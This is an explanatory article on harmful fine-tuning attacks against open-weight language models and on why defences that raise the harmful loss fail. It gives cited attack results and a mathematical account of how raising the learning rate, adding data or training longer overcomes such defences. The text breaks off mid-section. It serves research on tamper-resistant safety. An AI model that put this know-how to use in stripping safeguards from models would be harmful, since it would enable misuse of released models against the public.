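# Why defences that raise the harmful fine-tuning loss fail against stronger attacks: the trainability explanation

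## Harmful fine-tuning and what a defender can change before release

A safety-aligned language model is one that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning trains such a model further on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. A short run usually removes the refusals, and anyone with modest hardware can carry one out on an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. Researchers have responded with dozens of defences that a developer can build into the model before publication. Many of them try to make the model's prediction loss on harmful answers start high or fall slowly. Stronger attacks have defeated most of those that outsiders have tested. The trainability explanation is that these defences make attacks harder but leave the model able to learn from harmful data.

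### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which we can write together as $\theta$. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a request $x$ and a target answer made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

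$$\ell(\theta;x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

A model that gives every token of the answer probability 1 has a loss of 0. The loss rises to about 0.69 if each token has probability 1/2, and to about 4.6 if each has probability 1/100. The harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, is the average of this loss over harmful requests and compliant answers. An aligned model puts most of its probability on a refusal, so it gives the opening words of a compliant answer very low probability, and the loss on those words is high.

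The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights against the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t).$$

One such update is a step, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets its size. The model barely changes if $\eta$ is too small, while an $\eta$ that is too large makes the updates overshoot and can wreck the model. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, so each step uses a small sample called a batch. An epoch is one pass through the dataset. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most of the studies discussed here use AdamW, which keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to scale each weight's update separately.

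For example, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) attacked defended models with 9,000 harmful pairs in batches of eight, so one epoch took 1,125 steps and the full three-epoch attack took 3,375. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps and then declined, so the rate the paper gives for each run is the peak.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Many attacks instead use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a cheaper way to customise large models. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, a layer with weight matrix $\theta_0$ of size $k\times d$ computes

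$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x,$$

where $\theta_B$ has size $k\times r$, $\theta_A$ has size $r\times d$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $k$ or $d$. Training usually starts with $\theta_B$ at zero, so the addition has no effect at first. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. Afterwards the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ can simply be added into $\theta_0$, which leaves a model that runs at the same cost as the original.

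### How little harmful data it takes

The best-known early demonstration of harmful fine-tuning is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most harmful. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average from 1.13 to 4.75, for less than 20 US cents. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples took five gradient steps and raised its average from 1.06 to 3.58, while 100 examples raised it to 4.54.

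None of the 330 test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had become compliant in general rather than memorising ten answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that alignment training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar reading of earlier work, that safety training leaves harmful capabilities in the weights and bypasses them, so fine-tuning only has to recover them.

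Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, tracked the harmful loss while training a Llama-2 model, which they had aligned themselves, on harmful pairs. With more steps, the loss fell both on those pairs and on harmful pairs the model had never seen, while its answers became more harmful. Training on SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, raised the harmful loss slightly and left the answers about as safe as before. This link between harmful loss and harmful behaviour makes the loss an attractive target for a defender. But a model can lose its refusals in other ways too. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 for one epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, the share of test answers with the top harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

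Newer models are no harder to attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences. It searched over 40 configurations for nearly every pairing of model and attack, and scored answers with StrongREJECT, an automated judge with a scale from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while the model lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. Most of these runs used 1,350 training examples. In a smaller experiment with larger models, LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score of Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 72% to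 79% of the time.

### The defender moves first

A threat model specifies what each side can do. The most important feature of this one is that the defender acts only once, before release, and the attacker acts afterwards. The attacker can examine the released weights and choose the data, optimizer, learning rate and duration of training. If an attempt fails, the attacker loses only computing time and can start again from the original weights. The attacker's computing budget is usually assumed to be enough to fine-tune a model but not to train a comparable one from scratch. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also considers an attacker who controls the training settings within a certain budget.

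The defender controls only the starting point $\theta_0$ in the gradient descent equation. The defender cannot choose the learning rate $\eta$ or the number of steps, or add a penalty to the attacker's loss, so any protection must already be in the released weights.

An attack's intensity is the combination of its learning rate, number of harmful examples and number of steps. These can partly substitute for one another. Rosati and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-2 model whose harmfulness started at 0.05 on a classifier scale from 0 to 1. Training on 1,000 examples at the lowest of three learning rates raised it to 0.47. Using 10,000 examples at that rate instead raised it to 0.74, and doubling the rate with 1,000 examples raised it to 0.73.

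In a fine-tuning service, by contrast, the provider keeps the weights, and customers upload data and get access to a customised model. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the customer controls only the data, while the provider picks the algorithm and its settings and may filter what customers upload. The provider can also mix in safety data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the top harmfulness rating dropped from 91.8% to 23.0%. A defender who has published the weights cannot get this reduction, because the attacker would leave the safety examples out.

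Fine-tuning services can be attacked even when the provider controls them. OpenAI's moderation did not stop any of the attacks in that 2023 study, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that 340 examples removed GPT-4's guardrails in one case. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, though, a provider can respond to a new attack. Hossain and colleagues divide defences into those applied during alignment, during fine-tuning and after fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, only those applied during alignment are useful.

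An audit cited in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) found over 8,600 open-weight checkpoints with modified safety behaviour in public repositories, with tens of millions of downloads. Some of these may come from direct edits to the weights, which can also remove refusals, rather than from fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that malicious parties could fine-tune the company's open-weight models and concludes that testing before release should simulate this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did so by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Such a test estimates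 how bad a successful attack would be, but doesn't make the attack harder.

### What counts as success

An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still good enough to be useful, but heavy training can make a model comply while destroying its usefulness. When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings only to maximise harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. The model scored as highly harmful, but its help would have been of little use. Their main results therefore allow a relative accuracy loss of at most 10%. This limit is a convention, and raising it to 20% increases the measured harmfulness.

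Zloczower and colleagues express the two conditions as two losses, the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ and a capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$, which is the average prediction loss on tasks that measure general ability. The attacker needs to lower $\mathcal{L}_h$ without raising $\mathcal{L}_c$ much. A defender can therefore try to stop the model from becoming harmful (an anchoring defence) or to ruin its capability if it does (a self-destruction defence).

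### The immunization conditions

A defence must also leave the model worth releasing. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, set out four conditions that many later papers have adopted: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

Resistance concerns the attack itself. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness $f$ and a highest acceptable value $\phi$. The number of steps before an attack crosses the threshold is

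$$T(\theta_0) = \min\{\,t : f(\theta_t) > \phi\,\}.$$

A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training crosses the threshold, and weak resistance if the number of steps needed to cross it, $T$, exceeds what the attacker can run. Other studies place the threshold on the harmful loss or on accuracy at a harmful skill, and in each case the recovery time is the number of steps needed to reach it. Recovery time depends on the attack as well as the model, since a step at a high learning rate moves the weights further than a step at a low one. The paper therefore recommends testing with large datasets, many epochs and learning rates that range from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. It also recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

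Stability requires the defended model to perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks and not to become easier to manipulate through prompts. Generalization is necessary because the defender will not have the attacker's data. At a minimum, a defence built on one set of harmful examples should hold against different examples from the same domain. A harder requirement is that it hold against examples from another domain, for instance when the defence is built on toxic text and the attack uses harmful questions and answers.

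The fourth condition, trainability, requires that the defended model learn harmless tasks about as well as the undefended one, in a similar number of steps. The paper treats this condition as optional, since a model that could learn nothing new would still be protected. It argues for keeping the condition because people routinely adapt open models for research and commerce, and many of them would have an innocent reason to remove a defence that prevented this.

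"Trainability" in this sense is something the defender wants, and "benign trainability" is a clearer name for it. The trainability explanation concerns trainability on harmful data, which the defender wants to eliminate. This is how effectively gradient steps on harmful data reduce the harmful loss. The two kinds are hard to separate because they involve the same weights and optimizer, and only the examples differ. To meet all four conditions, a defender needs a starting point from which training works normally on, for example, a medical question-answering set but fails on a set of instructions for fraud.

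The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning and direct editing of weights, an acknowledged limitation.

### Datasets and measures of harm

Most of the experiments on harmful fine-tuning use BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse and violent crime. A typical question is how to steal safely from the cash register at work. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) uses separate training and test sets of 30,000 examples each, so that a model cannot score as harmful by repeating its training data.

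A second group of experiments measures knowledge. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and WMDP-Bio is its biosecurity part. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right. A developer may try to lower a model's accuracy towards that level before release, and an attack succeeds when accuracy rises again. The test is convenient because it needs no judge, but choosing the right letter is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. A low score also doesn't prove that the model has lost only hazardous knowledge. In Hossain and colleagues' data, changes in WMDP accuracy tend to go together with changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy, so general damage to the model can also lower its WMDP score.

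For free-form answers, researchers need a judge, normally another model. The scales differ, and so do the scores that an undefended model gets after a successful attack:

| Judge | Scale | Study | Undefended model after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a written policy | 1 to 5 | Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat: 4.54 |
| Classifier trained on BeaverTails | 0 to 1 | Rosati and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat: 0.74 |
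| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | 0 to 1 | Zloczower and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 0.528 |
| StrongREJECT, large model with a rubric | 0 to 1 | Hossain and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.88 |

A score of 0.5 means different things in the last two rows, even though they share a name and a scale, because the attacks, test questions and judges differ. When Hossain and colleagues applied both versions of StrongREJECT to the same attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.85 with the rubric and 0.76 with the fine-tuned model as the judge.

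StrongREJECT also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so a weak model can look safer than it is. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused about equally often, because the smaller model gave worse answers. Scoring methods that take less compute make cruder errors. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* uses a small classifier, which is less robust than the alternatives, because it has to run every ten training steps. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) found that its keyword-based score could rate a well-formed refusal as more harmful than a harmful answer, since the keywords overlapped with phrases that models use to refuse. It is therefore safest to compare any harmfulness score with that of an undefended copy of the same model, under the same attack and the same judge.

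## The trainability explanation and its mathematics

### The claim

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) put forward the trainability explanation alongside their own defence in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They argue that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder, but that the gradient on harmful examples "still effectively guides the reduction of the harmful fine-tuning loss". An attacker can therefore still make the model harmful by using a larger learning rate or more data.

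The claim fits a pattern in their experiments. They protected Llama-2-7b with each of five earlier defences and trained every version for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples, at learning rates from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$. All the models resisted the attack fairly well at the lowest rate. From $8\times10^{-5}$ upwards, most of them became much more harmful, while their average accuracy on four tests of general ability barely changed. Resisting the attack at the lowest rate is only modest evidence that a defence works, though. In another of their tests, where the attack used only half of the harm categories, an undefended model scored 27% on their harmfulness classifier at $2\times10^{-5}$ and 79% at $8\times10^{-5}$.

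A defence that raises the starting loss puts the model further from the attacker's goal. If each step still removes the same share of the remaining loss, the attack needs more steps, but the model is as trainable as before. Trainability also has to be measured separately from whether an attack succeeded, or the explanation would only restate the outcome.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The 2024 paper on representation noising (RepNoise), a defence that pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise, had already split the attacker's difficulty in two. Rosati and colleagues adapted a formula from research on transfer learning. It approximates the probability that training takes a model from its released weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_*$ that minimise the harmful loss:

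$$p(\theta_*,t_*\mid\theta_0,0)\;\approx\; e^{-[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_*)-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_0)]}\int e^{-\int_0^{t_*}\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t)\,dt}\,d\theta(t).$$

The first factor, the "static potential", depends only on the gap between the starting loss and the final loss. The integral, called "reachability", depends on the size of the gradients along the possible training paths. The difference between the two is close to the distinction between a high starting loss and ineffective training.

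Contrary to the trainability explanation, the paper's proof treats larger gradients as making the harmful weights harder to reach, so the paper recommends raising the harmful loss partly because this enlarges the gradients. In gradient descent, a larger gradient normally means faster progress, as long as the learning rate is stable. The first factor also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that a higher starting loss makes the transition less likely. As printed, it equals $e^{\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_*)}$, which grows as the starting loss rises. The derivation also omits the randomness of training and a curvature-dependent term, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate estimate would need both. The split provides useful vocabulary, but the formula is unreliable for estimating how long an attack will take.

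In their survey, Huang and colleagues say that one goal for a defender is to keep the loss on the attacker's examples very high even after fine-tuning, so that the harmful data are "untrainable". They list MLAC, Vaccine and TAR as defences that explored this. A high loss at release doesn't meet the goal, because the goal concerns the loss after the attack.

The survey also describes another way for a defence to succeed, in which the model learns the attacker's examples perfectly but still refuses every other harmful question. A lasting defence could therefore conceivably leave the model trainable, though Huang and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to build one this way.

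Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) also note in *Antibody* that defences acting only before fine-tuning provide static protection, which may not be flexible enough to cope with many training steps or a large learning rate.

### Why a higher starting loss buys little

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that quantifies trainability. They mainly study whether removing harmful information from a model guarantees slow recovery, but the bound applies to any model that meets its conditions.

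Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest value that the harmful loss can reach. The starting excess loss is $D=\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*$, and the attack succeeds once the excess has fallen to some smaller target $d$. The derivation needs two assumptions about the loss. The first is that the gradient is never too small while there is still loss to remove:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}^*\big).$$

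This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. The constant $\mu$ limits how small the gradient can be while the loss is above its minimum. If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient vanishes only at the minimum loss, so the path contains no high-loss plateau or poor local minimum where training would stop early.

The second assumption is a limit on curvature. If the weights move a distance $r$, the gradient changes by at most $c_{\max}r$. A gradient computed at one point is then still roughly right a short distance away, and for any learning rate $\eta\le 1/c_{\max}$ a step is certain to reduce the loss:

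$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

Putting the first inequality into the second shows that each step removes at least a fraction $\eta\mu$ of the remaining excess loss. After $t$ steps, at most $(1-\eta\mu)^tD$ is left. Setting this equal to $d$ and solving for $t$ gives a number of steps that is enough for the attack to succeed:

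$$T=\left\lceil\frac{\log(D/d)}{-\log(1-\eta\mu)}\right\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and the formula requires $\eta\mu$ to lie between 0 and 1.

The starting loss appears only inside a logarithm. Take a target of $d=0.5$:

| Starting excess loss $D$ | $\eta\mu$ | Steps sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 138 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 276 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 414 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 68 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1,386 |

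These values are illustrative, not measurements of any model. If the lowest possible loss is zero, a loss of 2 means that the model gives each token of the harmful answer a probability of about 1/7, and a loss of 8 means about 1/3,000. Raising the starting loss from 2 to 8 makes the harmful answer far less likely but only doubles the number of steps. Another fourfold increase adds the same 138 steps. An attacker starting from a loss of 8 can quadruple the learning rate and finish in 68 steps, faster than the original attack on the weaker defence.

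High losses are cheap to remove in this model because each step takes off a fixed fraction of what remains. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also give a one-weight example in which the step count is exact. The model has a single weight $\theta$, its prediction is $\theta$ itself, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ for a target $y$. With step size $\gamma$, every step multiplies the error by $1-\gamma$, so the time to bring the loss from $\ell_0$ down to $\epsilon$ is

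$$\left\lceil\frac{\log(\ell_0/\epsilon)}{-2\log(1-\gamma)}\right\rceil.$$

The curvature is the same everywhere, so any difference in recovery time comes from the starting loss alone, and it is again logarithmic.

### What the bound assumes

The constant $\mu$ is the product of two others, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. $\alpha$ describes how strongly the loss responds to a change in the model's outputs. If the answer is badly wrong, shifting the outputs in the right direction should lower the loss a lot. $\lambda$ describes how well small changes in the weights can produce the shift in outputs that would lower the loss. A model can have a large error and still be hard to train if its weights have almost no influence on the relevant outputs. Defences meant to make the harmful gradient useless are attempts to reduce $\lambda$.

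Both constants have to hold at every point along the training path, which is a strong requirement because they might be favourable at release and deteriorate later, or the reverse. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues point out that measuring only at release isn't enough when the model's internal features change during training. The bound also assumes that every step uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, whereas most real attacks use small batches and AdamW.

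With a squared error and a reachable target, $\alpha=1$ however large the error is. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a maximum size, so when the correct token has almost no probability, the loss falls by a roughly constant amount per step instead of a constant fraction. The value of $\alpha$ that holds over the whole path is therefore smaller if the path starts at a higher loss.

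The size of this effect can be calculated for a toy model that chooses between two tokens, has weights of constant influence and trains in very small steps. Reducing the loss from 8 to 0.5 takes about 2.7 times as long as reducing it from 2 to 0.5, whereas the formula with a fixed $\mu$ gives a ratio of 2. A defender therefore gains somewhat more from a high starting loss than the table suggests. At very high losses the extra time grows in proportion to the loss, but the attacker can still offset it by raising the learning rate in the same proportion, if training is stable at the higher rate.

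Under the bound, an attack that meets the assumptions needs at most $T$ steps but might need far fewer, so a large $T$ does not prove that a model is resistant. To prove resistance, a defender would need an upper limit on how much progress any permitted attack can make at each point. The bound does show that an attack meeting the assumptions will eventually succeed if gradients keep working throughout, meaning that $\mu$ stays above zero.

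A defender might instead try to increase the distance in weight space between the released model and a harmful one, since the standard bounds on training time depend directly on this distance. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* notes that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for many tasks, which is why fine-tuning is quick. Training the model to do badly on harmful data in order to increase the distance has proved ineffective.

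### Weakening the gradient

In the last row of the table, the defence weakens the gradient instead of raising the loss. If $\mu$ falls to a tenth of its original value, the attack takes about ten times as many steps. That slows the attack much more than quadrupling the loss does, and several defences aim for this effect.

Antibody is an explicit example. During alignment it penalises the amount by which the harmful loss could fall if the weights moved a short distance $\rho$. For a small $\rho$ this is approximately

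$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_h(\phi)\;\approx\;\rho\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|,$$

so a model with a low penalty sits in a flat region where harmful gradients are small. Nguyen and colleagues expect these gradients to be negligible when fine-tuning begins. Their full method adds a second stage during fine-tuning, which only a provider who keeps control of the weights can use.

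A flat region need not extend far. Zloczower and colleagues describe a released model in a nearly flat region of the harmful loss, where an attack makes little progress until further training moves the model to a steeper slope. They present this as one possible mechanism and note that some defences need not flatten the loss at all.

Even if the gradient stays weak for the whole attack, a larger learning rate may cancel the effect. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues demonstrate this in an experiment where the cancellation is exact. They took Pythia-160M, a small language model, froze it, and used its internal features $h$ to sort news articles into four topics. The features passed through a fixed matrix $B$ and a trainable matrix $A$:

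$$z=A(sBh).$$

The factor $s$ shrinks the features before they reach $A$. Every version started with $A=0$, so the initial predictions were identical and contained no information about the topic. The "attack" trained only $A$, for up to 500 steps, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small batches).

The result depends on $A$ only through the product $\tilde A=sA$. Write $\mathcal{L}_1$ for the loss when $s=1$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $A$ is $s\nabla\mathcal{L}_1(\tilde A)$, so one update is

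$$A\leftarrow A-\eta s\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_1(\tilde A).$$

Multiplying both sides by $s$ gives

$$\tilde A\leftarrow\tilde A-\eta s^2\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_1(\tilde A).$$

This is ordinary training at the learning rate $\eta s^2$. One factor of $s$ comes from the smaller gradient, and the other from the smaller effect that a change in $A$ has on the output. An attacker who uses $\eta/s^2$ recovers the original training path exactly, batch by batch.

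| Scale $s$ | Median steps to 70% accuracy at rate 0.1 | Rate that restores the $s=1$ path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 0.0625 | 31 | 25.6 |
| 0.03 | 136 | 111 |
| 0.02 | 306 | 250 |
| 0.015 | more than 500 | 444 |

If $s$ acts only as a change of learning rate, the number of steps multiplied by $s^2$ should be roughly constant once steps are small. This product is about 0.12 for the scales 0.0625, 0.03 and 0.02. At $s=0.015$, the same product would imply about 540 steps, just beyond the 500-step budget. A researcher who tested only the standard rate for 500 steps would have recorded this version as resistant in all five runs, although it would probably have crossed the threshold soon afterwards.

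The one exception is $s=0$, where the gradient is exactly zero, so no learning rate helps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues treat this as a control and don't claim that it would stop an attacker who can change the weights freely. Such an attacker could replace the zeroed matrix with a new one.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* gives reasons to doubt that a defender could place a whole language model at a point with high harmful loss and no useful gradient. Theory suggests that bad local minima, where the loss is high but every small move raises it, are rare in deep networks. Finding one on purpose is computationally intractable, and adding noise to gradient descent can move the model out of it.

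The experiment is also simpler than a real defence because it weakens every feature by the same factor. Suppose instead that one group of weights is $a$ times larger and another is $a$ times smaller, with the model's outputs unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, the first group's effective learning rate falls by a factor of $a^2$ and the second's rises by the same factor, so no single learning rate restores the original training path for both.

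### Optimizers that adjust for gradient size

AdamW and the older Adam, on which it is based, rescale each update, so the relation between gradient size and speed is different. If $\hat m_t$ is the running average of recent gradients and $\hat v_t$ that of their squares, Adam updates each weight by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, commonly $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

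If a defence makes every gradient 100 times smaller, $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ both shrink by a factor of 100 and the update hardly changes. The attack slows down only when the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. Shrinking the gradients uniformly therefore gives very little protection against Adam, even if the attacker doesn't change the learning rate.

In the news-topic experiment, Adam would remove one of the two factors of $s$. The smaller gradient would no longer matter, but a change in $A$ would still have a smaller effect on the output, so the effective learning rate would be about $\eta s$. At $s=0.02$, the attacker would need a learning rate 50 times larger, compared with 2,500 times for SGD. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove the exact equivalence only for SGD, and the estimate for Adam follows from its update rule.

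Adam doesn't help as much when a defence makes gradients inconsistent. If the useful part of the gradient shrinks while the random variation between batches stays the same, the variation keeps $\hat v_t$ large, so Adam no longer scales the useful part back up. The attacker can then average over more examples or take more steps. If the random parts are independent, averaging 100 batches reduces them tenfold and leaves the useful part unchanged.

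Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that this happens with RepNoise. They plotted two components of the gradients from 100 harmful and 100 harmless batches for one weight matrix. The RepNoise model's harmful gradients pointed in scattered directions but weren't clearly separate from the harmless ones. They argue that the accumulated harmful gradient therefore still resembles an ordinary training gradient, which would explain why more samples or a higher learning rate can defeat the defence. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plot covers one matrix and doesn't measure whether the accumulated gradient lowers the harmful loss.

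### Why curvature limits the learning rate

An attacker can offset a weaker gradient by raising the learning rate, but curvature limits how far the rate can be raised. For a single weight at a distance $x$ from its best value, with loss $\tfrac12cx^2$ and curvature $c$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to $(1-\eta c)x$. If $c=100$, a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.02, $x$ changes sign at every step but never shrinks, and at 0.03 the error doubles with every step.

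A language model has billions of weights, and its loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for all of them, which is why the step-count formula requires $\eta\le1/c_{\max}$. The fourfold increase in learning rate in the table meets this condition only if the original rate was at most a quarter of the limit.

At the largest rate the formula allows, $\eta\mu$ equals $\mu/c_{\max}$. When this ratio is small, the number of steps is approximately

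$$T\approx\frac{c_{\max}}{\mu}\log\frac{D}{d}.$$

An attacker who can choose the learning rate therefore cares about the ratio of $c_{\max}$ to $\mu$, not $\mu$ alone. Shrinking the features by $s$ in the news-topic experiment multiplies both by $s^2$ and leaves the ratio unchanged. A learning rate of 250 at $s=0.02$ is exactly as stable as a learning rate of 0.1 at $s=1$.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* argues that defences that simply flatten the harmful loss are unlikely to work, because lower curvature lets an attacker train stably at a larger learning rate. The paper leaves open the possibility that reducing curvature more selectively could give some resistance. To slow an attacker who tunes the learning rate, a defender has to weaken the useful gradient while some other direction remains sharply curved, or else add curvature.

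In practice, the range of usable learning rates is limited but not narrow. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat for the RepNoise paper, learning rates below $3\times10^{-5}$ didn't produce harmful models, while a rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, about 17 times as high, often left the model unable to write fluently. If a defence slowed training by a factor of less than 17 and didn't move the upper limit, an attacker might compensate by raising the learning rate alone. A greater slowdown would also require more training steps.

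### What the explanation predicts

At low attack intensity, a defended model should be less harmful than an undefended one after the same number of steps. This advantage is a delay, and a higher learning rate should shorten it. For small $\eta\mu$, the formula gives a recovery time of $T\approx\log(D/d)/(\eta\mu)$, so doubling the learning rate $\eta$ should roughly halve $T$.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports results that allow a rough check of the formula. It tests TAR, a defence trained against simulated attacks, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counts the steps needed to bring WMDP-Bio accuracy back above 60%. Recovery took 126 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, 76 at $8\times10^{-6}$ and 66 at $10^{-5}$. The product of rate and steps is nearly the same for all three, as the formula would suggest. At $3\times10^{-5}$ recovery still took 66 steps,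 with a lot of variation between runs, so the relation no longer held. At $10^{-6}$ the model had barely improved after 510 steps. These attacks used AdamW, to which the formula doesn't strictly apply.

If the explanation is right, a high-intensity attack should defeat the defence. For each defended model, some stable combination of learning rate, data and training time should lower the harmful loss about as far as in the undefended model. The explanation would be wrong about a defence that kept the harmful loss high at every stable learning rate, however long the attacker trained. It would be incomplete if the loss fell as usual but the model still refused new harmful requests, since the formula covers only the loss on the attacker's data.

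The model should also keep its general capability when the attack succeeds, as it did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. This prediction has weaker mathematical support than the other two, because the step-count formula doesn't include the capability loss. It also assumes that harmful weights lie close enough to the released ones for training to reach them without changing much else. That assumption is less safe at larger learning rates. All 72 attacks that Zloczower and colleagues ran on defended models left the model more harmful than at release, but in several, harmfulness rose only as capability fell.

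## How the defences raise the harmful loss

Ordinary safety training already raises the harmful loss. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, so the probability of a typical token in a harmful answer fell from about 1/5 to 1/50. A short attack still undoes this kind of training. Anchoring defences usually keep the refusal training and add to it.

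If the trainability explanation is right, these defences leave the attacker with a gradient that can still lower the harmful loss. This is clearly true of gradient ascent, which only raises the loss. RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster and TAR are also meant to affect what happens after the attacker starts training, but they can be trained for that only near the released weights or over a short simulated attack.

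Below, $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the refusal loss, the average loss on refusals to harmful requests. It is low when the model refuses confidently. The defender chooses the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to balance one term against another.

### Gradient ascent and the adversarial loss

The simplest defence is to run the attack backwards. Gradient ascent moves the weights along the harmful gradient instead of against it:

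$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t).$$

Each step makes the harmful answers less likely, but the rule doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so the updates can continue until the model can't write at all. Rosati and colleagues used gradient ascent as a comparison in the RepNoise paper, and raising the harmful loss this way did not make the answers safer. Before any attack, their classifier scored the resulting model 0.24 for harmfulness, against 0.05 for the Llama-2 model they had started from.

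They therefore also tested an "adversarial loss", which adds ordinary training on harmless text:

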